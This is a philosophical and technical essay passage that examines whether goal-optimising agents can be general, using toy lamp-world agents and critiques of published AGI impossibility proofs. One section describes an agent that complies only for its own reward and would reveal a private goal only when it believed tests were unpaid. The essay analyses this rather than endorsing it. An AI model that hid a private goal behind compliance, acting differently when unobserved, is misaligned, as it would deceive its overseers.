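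This works only if both environments have the same weight. Alexander and Hutter therefore modify the reference machine so that every program starts with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. NEG reverses the rewards, so the shortest programs for an environment and its dual have the same length. On any such machine, an agent that ignores rewards has a universal intelligence of exactly 0, the midpoint of the scale from −1 to 1, which corresponds to 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

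They defend the symmetry by arguing that treating positive numbers as rewards and negative ones as punishments is only a convention. That is a good reason to use a symmetric machine for measuring how well agents respond to rewards, but the original definition doesn't require one. On an asymmetric machine, a simple environment that gives every agent the maximum reward can have so much weight that they all have positive scores. Symmetry also leaves much of the choice of machine open, because it fixes the scores of agents that ignore rewards but not the ranking of the rest.

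By the theorem, G also scores 0, because it follows the display and never checks its reward. The dual of a lamp world with an accurate display is one with a misleading display, where G loses everything it gained in the first. W does well in both because it learns from the reward. An agent can avoid this result only if it responds to the signal that carries the scored goal, which in universal intelligence is the reward. An instruction helps only if the agent can check that following it increases its reward.

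Agents that consistently minimise reward have negative scores. Alexander and Hutter compare them to someone who gets every question wrong in a true-or-false test, which takes as much knowledge as getting every question right. They suggest that the absolute value of the score is an equally valid measure if we want to allow for agents that try to do badly. They link this to the orthogonality thesis, since a capable agent might want punishment. F's score is 0, so taking the absolute value doesn't change it. An agent scores high on this measure only if it opposes the scored goal much more often than it serves it, or the reverse.

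### Why the proof isn't evidence against optimisation

R has no goal but gets the same average as F, as would a stone resting on the left switch. The proof assumes only that the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the scored goal, so it holds whether or not the agent is maximising anything.

G and W are also optimisers, and no agent can average more than their 0.95 on the four lamp tasks. An agent doesn't have to be a very good optimiser to beat F. Suppose a clumsy version of G presses the switch it intends to only 80 per cent of the time. It averages 0.5 on the first press, before it knows the wiring, and 0.8 on each of the other nine, which gives 0.77 overall. F does worse even though it executes its plan perfectly, because the plan is wrong for half the tasks.

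The proof also depends on including opposite tasks in equal numbers. This assumption is natural for two interchangeable lamps, but less so for a hospital, where very few people want patients to be made worse. If 99 per cent of tasks reward curing patients, an agent that always tries to cure them loses very little by ignoring its instructions. Someone who uses the proof against a particular optimiser therefore has to show that its goal conflicts with a large share of the tasks that matter.

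### An agent that complies for its own reasons

A fixed-goal optimiser may also act on the scored goal. Suppose an agent C, like F, wants lamp A on for as long as possible. C expects that after the episode an operator will leave lamp A on for 100 steps for every step the target lamp was on. If the target is B, each step spent lighting lamp A instead of B gives C one step of lamp A now but forfeits 100 later, so C lights lamp B.

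C presses the same switches as G and gets the same four scores, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9. Nobody can tell from its behaviour on these tasks that it cares only about lamp A. Legg and Hutter's animal that does tricks for treats is a harmless example, as is an employee who works hard only for the salary.

C's compliance depends on how the operator pays. If the operator instead gave a large fixed payment for any score of 0.9 or more, C would do better on B-straight by lighting lamp A for one step and settling for 0.9. An evaluator who saw this might suspect a private goal, but a single wrong press could also be a mistake. If the operator stopped the payments and C knew it, C would behave like F and score 0 and 0.1 on the lamp B tasks. Tests without payment could therefore expose C, but only if C believed that no payment depended on the results.

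*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result about training. It considers two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but very different ones in some other situation. If training may produce any capable agent that does as well as possible in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal and does very badly by the intended one in that other situation. Good behaviour in training therefore can't guarantee that an agent pursues the intended goal, though the proof doesn't establish how often training would produce an agent that doesn't.

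C is a counterexample to the claim that no fixed-goal optimiser can be general, at least if we measure generality by performance on these tasks. It has a single fixed goal and the highest average score any agent can achieve. The proof about opposite tasks doesn't apply to C because C uses the display. So a fixed goal leads to a low score only if the agent also has no good reason to serve other goals.

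C would still refuse some tasks. If the task were to destroy lamp A permanently, the operator couldn't reward C afterwards, and C would have no reason to do the task if rewarded in advance. Any agent that cares about only one thing will probably refuse to destroy that thing permanently. But a single refusal rules out generality only if "general" means willing to do everything. If C refuses one task in a thousand for this reason, it can still cover 99.9 per cent of them, and many people would refuse a larger share on moral grounds.

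### What a real clash would need

To show that optimisation itself makes agents less general, we need a separation result. This is a proof that every optimiser of a stated kind does worse than some other agent with the same memory, computing time and opportunities to learn. Equal resources matter because a chess program on a phone may lose to one on a supercomputer for reasons unrelated to goals.

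The proof about opposite tasks is technically a separation result, since every agent that ignores the scored goal averages 0.5 while G averages 0.95 with the same ten presses. But it would not satisfy someone who thinks single-minded machines must be stupid, because F already has the skill to light lamp B and would match G if given a good enough reason. A more convincing result would reward the optimiser's success with whatever it values and show that the rival still scores higher. It would also have to describe the optimisers without assuming that they ignore or fail at other goals.

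Other impossibility results don't meet these conditions. Lu and colleagues prove that a suboptimal memoryless agent must eventually fall below any fixed standard as goals get longer. Their result exempts only memoryless agents that optimise perfectly, so it can't be an argument against optimising. Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialisation partly by analogy with biology, citing research suggesting that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. That is a disadvantage of being a generalist, and a system could specialise whether or not its goals were fixed.

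### Does a narrow goal lead to narrow knowledge?

The most promising argument for a real clash starts from the fact that learning takes effort. An agent with one goal might study only what that goal requires, and then lack the knowledge for other tasks even when it has an incentive to try them.

Suppose there are ten rooms, each with a pair of lamps and its own wiring, which is equally likely to be straight or crossed. Agent N cares only about lamp A in the first room. Before a test, each agent may make up to ten practice presses. N presses once in the first room, learns the wiring there and stops, because more practice takes effort and would not help it. A rival presses once in every room.

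The test then puts each agent in a random room, names a target lamp and allows one press. N will be rewarded with a lot of lamp A time if it succeeds, so it tries its best. It always succeeds in the first room and half the time in the others, so its average score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, compared with 1.0 for the rival.

This is a genuine separation result, though a small one, and N's failure comes from ignorance instead of unwillingness. But it depends on several assumptions, and changing any of them can remove or shrink the gap:

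- N doesn't expect the test. If it knew about the payment in advance, it would practise in every room and score 1.0.
- What N learns in one room is useless in the others. If all the rooms had the same wiring, one practice press would be enough for all of them.
- N can't learn during the test. If the test lasted ten presses, N would average 0.955 and the rival 1.0.
- N's goal doesn't depend on the other rooms. If they supplied the electricity for lamp A, N might have to learn how their switches worked.

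The rival could itself be an optimiser, for example one that wants to do well in the test. And an agent with no goal would know as little as N if it practised only in the first room out of habit. So the result is about agents that study too narrowly, and it applies to optimisers only if their goals make them do so.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) provides the mathematics for a larger version. A learner first explores a world without knowing what will earn reward. It then receives a reward function, which gives the reward for each action in each state, and must plan without exploring further. The world has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. The plan's expected total reward must be within ε of the best possible.

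Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning to do this for one reward function known in advance takes about

SAH² / ε² episodes,

whereas preparing for every possible reward function takes at least about

S²AH² / ε² episodes.

The second number is S times the first, so in a world with 1,000 states, preparing for any goal can take about 1,000 times as much exploration as preparing for one. Roughly, a learner with one known goal needs to know how good the next state will be on average after each action, while a learner that must be ready for any goal needs the probability of every possible next state.

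Jin and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit, although the number of episodes it needs grows faster with H. It takes each state in turn and learns a policy for reaching it, then uses these policies to collect data throughout the environment. It can ignore states that even the best policy rarely reaches, because they make little difference to the total reward.

We could try to turn this into a clash by giving two agents enough episodes to prepare for every reward function. Exploration carries a small penalty for the optimiser, so it stops exploring once it can serve its own goal well, while the rival explores for all its episodes. If S is large, the optimiser may stop far below the lower bound, and in some worlds it then can't do well for every new goal without learning more, although the rival can. This would be a theorem about optimisers that don't expect to serve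 other goals, in worlds where they can't learn more once the new goal arrives.

The comparison would not quite be under equal resources. The two agents have equal allowances, but the rival may use 1,000 times as much experience. If we instead limit both to the number of episodes the optimiser uses, the lower bound applies to the rival too, since it covers every learner. The rival might still be better prepared for most goals, but that would need a separate proof.

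The bound also applies to a learner that must be ready for every possible reward function. If there are only ten other goals and the learner knows them in advance, it can learn for each in turn, which takes about ten times the effort of learning for one. And the bound comes from the hardest worlds with a given number of states, where the learner may be unable to infer anything about one state from what happens in another.

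With more structure, the extra episodes needed to prepare for every reward function may no longer grow with the number of states. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) studies linear Markov decision processes, in which *d* known features determine how actions lead from one state to the next. Preparing for every reward function then takes about *d*²H⁵/ε² episodes, and even learning for one known reward function can take at least about *d*²H²/ε². The two grow at the same rate except in H, and neither depends on the number of states. If 20 features describe a world with a million states, preparing for every reward function therefore doesn't require the additional factor of a million.

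Whether limited learning makes real optimisers less general therefore depends on the goal and on how much the knowledge needed for different goals overlaps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is good at many long goals must have a model of its world, but their theorem doesn't imply this for an agent with one goal. An agent whose goal is to keep one lamp on may never need to learn about anything outside the room. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has reasons to learn about metals, energy, transport and people, so the assumption that an agent learns only narrowly is least plausible in this case, which is the one under debate.

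### How recent comparisons treat goals

Several recent papers compare definitions of intelligence or AGI. They agree that how a system is judged can depend on the definition, but they say less about whose goal the system has to serve.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* comes closest. The paper scores five families of AGI definitions on five criteria, including whether a definition specifies if an AGI must set its own goals. On that criterion, only the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues get the top mark, because they grade autonomy separately from performance and breadth. Definitions based on outperforming people get the lowest mark. Skill-acquisition efficiency gets the middle mark because it leaves unclear whether success on tasks set by someone else is enough. This fits the verdict here that its learner has no stated motive.

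But setting one's own goals is different from having a private goal. F's programmer chose its private goal, and C has a private goal while doing whatever the display shows. A definition could specify exactly how much autonomy an AGI needs without settling how to score F or C.

The paper also tests the claim that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the performance definition could support the claim. The definitions based on psychological tests and skill acquisition did not, and the economic definition gave no clear answer without evidence that the systems could replace workers. The general lesson that the answer depends on the definition is sound, though a single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring. The systems have also changed since then, and the verdict on skill acquisition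 relied on a best ARC-AGI-2 competition score of 24 per cent, which entrants have since far exceeded.

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions by whether a system must be able to do tasks or learn them, and by which tasks count. They object that some definitions are infeasible and others inconsistent, but neither objection concerns goals. In calling universal intelligence infeasible, they also treat it as a target, but a measure can rank real agents even if none comes close to the maximum.

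Chen compares six definitions using the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's four criteria, which are similarity to the ordinary meaning, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Chen's objection to defining intelligence as reward maximisation resembles the original complaint about paperclips. A laundry robot rewarded for cleaning clothes might dirty clean ones to wash them again, and Chen thinks that disregarding everything except the reward doesn't match what people mean by intelligence. This objection concerns the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", and the robot could still get the highest possible score under the reward definition.

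Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions. This again changes where the goal enters the definition, because we have to decide what counts as a benefit. If "benefit" means success by the agent's own standards, F is as intelligent as G in the two-lamp world, since each averages 0.95 by its own goal. The clash then disappears without any change in how F behaves.

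By contrast, Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, describes general systems as ones that go beyond adapting "by forming their own goals". By this standard, F isn't general because a programmer gave it its goal, and G isn't because it takes its goals from the display. The clash is now between generality and taking goals from others. A machine that formed its own goal of making paperclips and never gave it up would meet the requirement.

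## What must an impossibility claim about generality fix, and do published proofs fix it?

An impossibility theorem shows that a set of assumptions cannot all be true. Its implications for real machines depend on what those assumptions are and whether their terms mean what readers take them to mean. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some theorems about AI are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions. For example, they don't consider the proof that superhuman AI is unpredictable fully rigorous, and they question its definition of "superhuman". They accept the law of requisite variety, which concerns how complex a controller has to be, only for a controller with perfect information and infinite speed.

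A claim that optimisers cannot be general has to fix eight things:

1. The class of agents and their resources. Without this, an agent's failure may show only that it had too little time or memory.
2. The measure of generality. Without one, two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is general.
3. The tasks and their weights. If these are open, the proof can rest on tasks that nobody will ever set.
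4. Whose goal is scored, and whether the agent can see it. Otherwise we can't separate an agent that is unable to do the task from one that is unwilling or uninformed.
5. A meaning of "optimisation" that excludes something. If every agent maximises some utility function, a claim about optimisers is a claim about everything.
6. The quantifiers, meaning whether the agent fails on all tasks, most tasks or some task. People can otherwise mistake a proof that every agent fails somewhere for a proof that it fails nearly everywhere.
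7. A comparison with agents that do not optimise. Without it, the limit may apply just as much to people and to stones.
8. The link from the model to real systems. Without it, a theorem can be true and have no bearing on any machine that anyone could build.

An argument can fix most of the items on this list and still prove very little. For example, the proof that F averages 0.5 on the lamp tasks fixes most of them, but it shows only that an agent that ignores instructions loses marks when half of the instructions require the opposite of what it wants.

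### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve large cases. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

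In their proof, an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, tries to build such a system from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Ingenia needs a program, no longer than a set limit, that picks suitable behaviour somewhat more often than random guessing would. If there are 100 possible actions and a person might take any of five of them, guessing is right 5 per cent of the time. The program has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get more complex.

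According to the theorem, even this seemingly modest requirement is intractable. The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to one problem would also solve another that mathematicians already know to be hard. In the hard problem here, we are given examples labelled yes or no, promised that one of two cases holds, and asked to decide which. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

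If Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. We would know that a perfect program exists if the resulting program beat the coin, and that none exists if it didn't. So Ingenia's method would solve the hard problem too. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch-language site, reported on a talk by van Rooij and described the result as NP-hardness "without additional assumptions on the class of models". An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

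*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) gives the best reply. The reduction needs a learner that can handle examples from any source a computer can sample quickly, but the conclusion is about one source, human behaviour. Some sources are practically impossible to learn from, such as a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that it can't feasibly be recovered. But chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs are highly structured, so a method could learn from people even if it failed on scrambled data.

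Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet". No step of the mathematics changes, so the argument would prove that computers can't learn to classify those photographs, which they learned to do years ago. It would also prove that they can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones. The mistake is to assume that if the general problem is hard, a particular case must be hard too. Sudoku on grids of unlimited size is NP-hard, for example, but a newspaper puzzle may take ten minutes to solve.

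Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a reliable lower bound on the real difficulty because they gave Ingenia idealised conditions. Guerzhoy answers that these conditions make the task easier in some ways, but that having to cope with every possible source may make it much harder.

Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including the scrambling ones, and that human behaviour therefore contains parts nobody can learn. People have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the examples include the paper, learning may become much easier, and if they leave it out, the task becomes unnatural. No one can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but we wouldn't call someone unintelligent for failing to.

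Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof but, as Guerzhoy says, does not show that learning human behaviour is feasible. Even a repaired proof would concern imitation, which is a strange measure of generality because a program would do badly at matching human moves if it always played better chess than any person. The theorem also covers every fast method of learning from examples, so it is not specific to optimisers.

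### Can a number stand for every reward?

*The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) argues that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to AGI, because some tasks need a richer reward scale than the real numbers it uses.

If you add the same positive amount enough times, the total will exceed any given real number. This is the Archimedean property of the real numbers. Alexander asks us to imagine an endless series of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the one before, and another song significantly more beautiful than all of them. Suppose "significantly more beautiful" means scoring at least one point higher, and we give the best song 1,000 points. If the first song in the series gets zero points, the second needs at least one, the third at least two, and song number 1,001 at least 1,000. But the best song should score at least one point more than song number 1,001.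 If we raise the best song's score, a later song in the series will still reach it.

Musical beauty may not work like this, so Alexander also gives a mathematical case. A series of theories begins with the usual axioms of arithmetic, and each later theory adds an axiom that the previous one is consistent. Each theory is stronger than the last, and adding an axiom that the whole series together is consistent gives a theory stronger than all of them. An agent could be given the task of writing theories that are as strong as possible. Alexander holds that an AGI should at least be able to understand and attempt this task, however badly, and that no real-number reward can describe it correctly.

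The theorem is correct, but it rules out less than it seems to. Real numbers can put all the songs in the right order. We could score the songs in the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and give the best song a 2. An agent using these scores would always choose the better of two songs. But the gaps between neighbouring scores can't all stay above a fixed minimum. Alexander notes that the later songs get almost equal scores, so small measurement errors would exceed the differences.

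The gaps also matter when an agent has to weigh rewards against delay. In Alexander's example, a red button always gives a reward of 1, while a blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nothing on other presses. Suppose the designers replace infinity with a million. After press 1,048,576 of the blue button, its next reward is another 1,048,576 presses away. The red button would give more than a million in that time, so the agent switches to red, although an infinite reward would be worth any wait.

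That example requires a machine that runs forever. If the machine will make at most a trillion presses, a reward of two trillion works as well as an infinite one. The song example has the same weakness. A piano has 88 keys, so there are only finitely many tunes of up to 10,000 notes, and a finite collection can't contain an endless series of improvements. Alexander is right that hand-picking a large enough number for every real environment would be laborious, but that is an engineering difficulty.

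An agent can also attempt goals that its reward can't represent. G gets its goal from the display. Similarly, we could train a language model using ordinary numbers as rewards, then ask it in words for a theory stronger than the last one. The model would get the goal from the request, whatever scale the training used.

Alexander suggests two remedies. Trainers could tell the agent which of two results is better instead of scoring each, or they could score results with a number system that includes infinite and infinitely small quantities. Formal Laurent series include some infinite numbers, but too few to represent the strength of theories. The hyperreals depend on an object that mathematicians can prove exists but can't explicitly construct. Alexander finds the surreal numbers, which contain both systems, the most promising, but doesn't call them practical. An agent trained with either remedy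 still optimises, so the argument applies to the scale of rewards rather than to optimisation itself.

The theorem could equally count against measures of intelligence. If there is an endless series of ever more intelligent machines and another machine significantly more intelligent than all of them, any single real-number score, such as universal intelligence, must misrepresent some of the differences.

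### A game that a superhuman machine is supposed to lose

*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) uses a proof from game theory, the study of decisions in which each player's result depends on what the others do. In the paper, an AI is superhuman if it outperforms a representative human in at least one game, is not outperformed in any game, and never plays in a way that experts would call below average. The players swap roles and repeat each game, and the one with the higher expected payoff outperforms the other.

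Ismail then assumes that the human can read the AI's source code and so knows its strategy, that the human makes the best possible reply, and that the AI can't predict the human. Ismail's theorem is that no superhuman AI exists under these assumptions.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue while the total payout grows. In a version with 20 steps, whoever stops at step *t* gets *t* + 1 dollars, and the other player gets *t* − 1. If nobody stops, the player who moved first gets 22 and the other gets 20.

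At step 20, stopping pays 21 and continuing pays 20, so a player who wants the most money stops. Knowing this, the other player should stop at step 19, and so on back to step 1, where the first player stops and takes 2 dollars while the other gets nothing. People rarely play that way. Experiments have repeatedly found that in long games of this kind, players continue at first and earn much more.

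An AI that stops immediately is therefore below average. If it continues, the human reads its plan, stops one step earlier and outperforms it, so the AI isn't superhuman. For example, if the AI intends to stop at step 16, the human stops at step 15 and gets 16 dollars to the AI's 14.

This works if the human can predict every move, but Ismail's definitions allow strategies that involve chance. The proof asserts that the player making the best reply still comes out ahead, unless the AI is very likely to stop at the first step. That is false in the game above. Suppose the AI moves second, and at step 10 it stops with probability 0.6 and otherwise never stops. The human can stop at step 9 for 10 dollars, or wait and expect

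0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 22 = 14.2 dollars.

Waiting is the best reply, and it gives the AI

0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 20 = 14.6 dollars.

If the AI moves first and does the same thing at step 9, it earns 13.6 dollars on average, and the human's best reply earns 13.2. So in both roles the AI earns more than a human who knows its strategy and replies perfectly. The 2022 proof therefore works only if the AI doesn't randomise or the game is different.

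The definition of "outperform" causes more trouble. The AI that lost by 14 dollars to 16 made more than four times the 3 dollars it would have got by stopping at its first turn. If its goal was to make money, it did well. But the definition scores the AI on whether it made more than the other player, which treats a game with room for cooperation as a contest and replaces the goal set by the game's payoffs.

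The exposed player doesn't have to be a machine, either. A brilliant human whose plans were open to a rational opponent would lose in the same way. In the proof, only the human opponent has to optimise, so it can hardly show that optimising makes an agent less capable.

Ismail discusses what happens without each of the theorem's assumptions. If the human can't read the code, replies badly or becomes predictable, a superhuman AI may exist. The paper therefore recommends strict regulation of attempts to clone human brains digitally, and wide access to AI research. *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence* (Ismail, 2024) presents a later version as four assumptions that are inconsistent together but become consistent if we relax any one. The theorem has little force as a forecast about real machines, because having a large neural network's code is very different from knowing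 what it will do at every step of a game.

### Does learning a second task erase the first?

*Optimisation Is Not What You Need* (Ibias, 2025) comes closest to saying outright that optimisation prevents generality. Its argument concerns catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on a new task abruptly loses its skill at an old one. Researchers have known about this problem since 1989 and have many ways of reducing it. Ibias claims to prove that it is unavoidable for any method that learns by adjusting weights (the numbers inside the system) to minimise a loss (a measure of error). The paper concludes that a "single, huge neural network will be unable to solve multiple, different tasks".

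The whole proof depends on the theorem that solutions to two different training problems can give the same answers on both sets of examples only if their weights are identical. Learning anything new changes the weights, so by the theorem it must also change the old answers.

A system with two weights is enough to refute this. It takes two numbers as input and computes

output = *a* × (first number) + *b* × (second number).

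Both weights start at 0. In the first task, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3, so training sets *a* to 3. In the second task, the input is (0, 1) and the right answer is 5. The standard training method, gradient descent, changes each weight according to how much it affects the error. Since the first input number is now 0, *a* has no effect and stays at 3, while *b* rises to 5. The system has learned the second task by changing its weights, and it still answers 3 on the first.

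Ibias exempts look-up tables from the theorem because they don't generalise, but this system does. It gives 6 and 8 for the inputs (2, 0) and (1, 1), which it has never seen. Large networks share more weights between tasks, so they often forget, but the theorem can't determine how much. The formal definition also counts any change in an old answer, however slight, as catastrophic.

A second theorem, that these methods always overfit, relies on the same faulty step. Overfitting here means that fitting the training data makes a method fail on new data. But a program that learns to multiply by 2 from the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 also gets 3 → 6 right.

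A correct theorem about forgetting would still not support the conclusion about multiple tasks, because it would concern training on one task after another. Developers can mix the tasks and train on all of them at once. The mixture is one training problem, and by Ibias's own results, a system doesn't forget while the problem stays the same. Ibias also allows that several connected networks, each trained on one task, could together do many tasks. Optimisation would have produced every part of such a system.

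As an alternative, Ibias tests Unsupervised Cognition, an algorithm that builds a separate representation of each input. After training on a breast cancer data set, it classified 95.32 per cent of test cases correctly. After further training on diabetes data, it classified 69.70 per cent of those test cases correctly, and its breast cancer score did not change. Reversing the order made no difference. This shows that the algorithm can learn these two tasks in turn, but two separate classifiers, each trained in the usual way, would pass the same test. Ibias did not test a neural network for comparison, and calls the experiment limited in scope.

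"Optimisation" here means the training that produced a system, so even a sound version of this proof would not be about paperclip maximisers as such.

### Complex systems, infinite choices and safety certificates

Some arguments make the much wider claim that no computer of any kind could be generally intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend this claim, also the position of their earlier book, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that human beings and their surroundings are complex systems, that mathematics can model such systems only partially, and that computers can only run mathematical models.

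The crucial step concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long run matches the average over many runs. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 per cent per round. But a typical player, who wins once and loses once in two rounds, ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a decline of about 5 per cent per round. They argue that human life is non-ergodic in more complicated ways, so the situations a machine meets in use will differ from those it was trained on. If so, low error in training does not guarantee low error in use.

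However, the lack of a guarantee does not prove that a machine will fail. People also learn from a limited past and face situations unlike any they have known, and Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain copes with such situations without preparation. If one physical system can do this, we need a reason why no machine could. They answer that nobody can obtain the necessary model. To simulate a brain exactly, for example, we would need the initial quantum state of about 10^26 particles.

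In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) replies to the book that AGI has to come within the range of human ability, perhaps by other means, but doesn't have to copy a brain perfectly. A self-driving car can be worth having even if it causes some serious accidents, as long as it causes fewer than people do. Rapaport also points out that "no known type of mathematical model" is a weaker claim than "no possible type", and that the book argues only for the weaker one. The reply is convincing on both points. The 2026 paper restates the demand for a model of the brain's total behaviour without showing that general intelligence needs one.

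The "infinite choice barrier", an argument that circulates online as a formal proof that AGI is impossible, is easier to answer. It claims that every program that always gives an answer gets some problem badly wrong. The supposed proof goes from the fact that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program is nearly optimal on all problems to the conclusion that no program is nearly optimal on all problems. This is plainly an error. For example, it is easy to write a program that prints "hello", even though no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever print it.

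Even if the theorem were true, it would establish only one failure per program. The argument defines AGI as matching people on every cognitive task, so a failure would count against AGI only if people could solve the problem. But the argument applies a double standard, because it requires algorithms to be right and requires people only to reach a decision, even though they "may still be wrong".

Another claim in the argument is that a system with a fixed set of symbols can't form new concepts, so a machine trained on Newton's physics could never arrive at relative time. But Einstein expressed that idea in an existing alphabet. Fixed sets of letters and computer instructions can be combined into an unlimited number of sentences and programs.

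*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues that generality conflicts with certification, and extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next rewrite. The paper infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and calls such systems narrow. It also argues that asking a second AGI to supervise the first doesn't help, because someone would then have to certify the supervisor.

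That inference rests on defining generality by what a system can express. Under this definition, a general system must be able to run any program, given enough memory, and to rewrite itself without limit. Neither ability is the same as doing well at many tasks. A hobbyist's toy computer could run any program if it had enough memory, and a system that outperformed people at every job would count as narrow if it never changed its own code. According to the paper, it may still be possible to verify one fixed system at one moment.

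Logical limits of this kind usually apply to people as well as machines. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies incompleteness to language models. Incompleteness is the fact that any sufficiently powerful consistent system of axioms leaves some statements undecided. The paper concedes that human mathematical reasoning has the same limit if modeled as a finite formal system. People are the standard example of general intelligence, so a limit they share can't prevent a machine from being general.

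### When a theorem forbids what machines already do

If a theorem seems to rule out something that already exists, either one of its premises is false or it uses its terms in an unusual sense. We can't tell which by observation, but the conflict gives us a reason to check the proof.

The clearest case is Ibias's conclusion that a network trained by minimising a loss can't do several different tasks. Developers train language models this way, and by late 2026 a single model could do mathematics, write code, translate and learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The theorem must therefore contain a mistake, and the two-weight example shows where it is. Forgetting can still be a practical problem even though the theorem is false.

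Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem describes how the difficulty grows as problems get larger, so success at any one size can't contradict it. But success does count against applying the theorem to human behaviour. Ingenia's program only has to beat chance, and one version of its task is predicting the next word that a person wrote. A language model that chooses among 50,000 words is right far more often than once in 50,000 attempts. We would expect this if human behaviour is much easier to learn than the worst source the proof allows.

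Landgrebe and Smith reject evidence from tests because developers often train, deliberately or not, on the questions. They have good examples. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, it found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, and models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith also admit that a bad test doesn't show that a machine lacks the ability. They predict that tests made of fresh, withheld material will show that machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training.

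The winning system in the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition solved more than 90 per cent of the private puzzles without internet access, which bears on this prediction. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the private puzzles share a format with public ones, while problems in life have no set format. That is a fair point about how far the result extends, but they would be retreating from the prediction, since the system did solve puzzles it had not seen.

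High scores can refute a claim that machines will never do a particular thing, but no finite set of scores shows that a machine can do everything a person can. What the scores show also depends on the meaning of "optimiser". Today's models are trained by optimisation and largely take their goals from instructions, so their success counts against the view that optimisation in training prevents breadth. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that keeps one private goal whatever anyone asks, such as a paperclip maximiser, because nobody has built one and given it these tests.

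### What each argument fixes

In this table, "fixes" means that the argument states the item clearly enough for someone to check, whether or not the proof is sound.

| Argument | Fixes | Leaves open or gets wrong | Does it single out optimisers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Rooij and colleagues: learning from people is intractable | Agents and resources; measure; scored goal | Tasks and quantifiers (any source of examples, where the claim concerns one); optimisation; comparison; link to real systems | No, it limits every fast learning method |
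| Alexander: real-number rewards can't express some tasks | Scored goal; meaning of optimisation; quantifiers (some task) | Resources; measure; weights of tasks; comparison; link to real systems (needs endlessly many outcomes) | No, agents that maximise on a richer scale escape |
| Ismail: a human who reads the code wins | Agents; measure; tasks; quantifiers | Scored goal (earning more than the opponent replaces earning a lot); optimisation; comparison; link to real systems | No, it concerns players with exposed plans, and the human is the optimiser |
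| Ibias: learning by optimisation means forgetting | Agents; meaning of optimisation; quantifiers | Measure; tasks and weights; scored goal; comparison (one rival, two data sets); link to real systems | Yes, if that means systems trained to minimise a loss, but the proof fails |
| Landgrebe and Smith: no model of a complex system is good enough | Agents (all computers); quantifiers (no machine, ever) | Measure; tasks and weights; scored goal; optimisation; comparison (people face the same world); link to real systems | No, it is meant to limit every algorithm |
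| Infinite choice barrier | Agents (all programs that always answer) | Everything else, including the quantifiers (one failure stands in for general failure) | No, it is meant to limit every algorithm |
| *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* | Agents (able to run any program and rewrite themselves); quantifiers (no checker is right about all of them) | Measure (what a system can express replaces performance); tasks and weights; scored goal; optimisation; comparison; link to real systems | No, it limits every method of certification |
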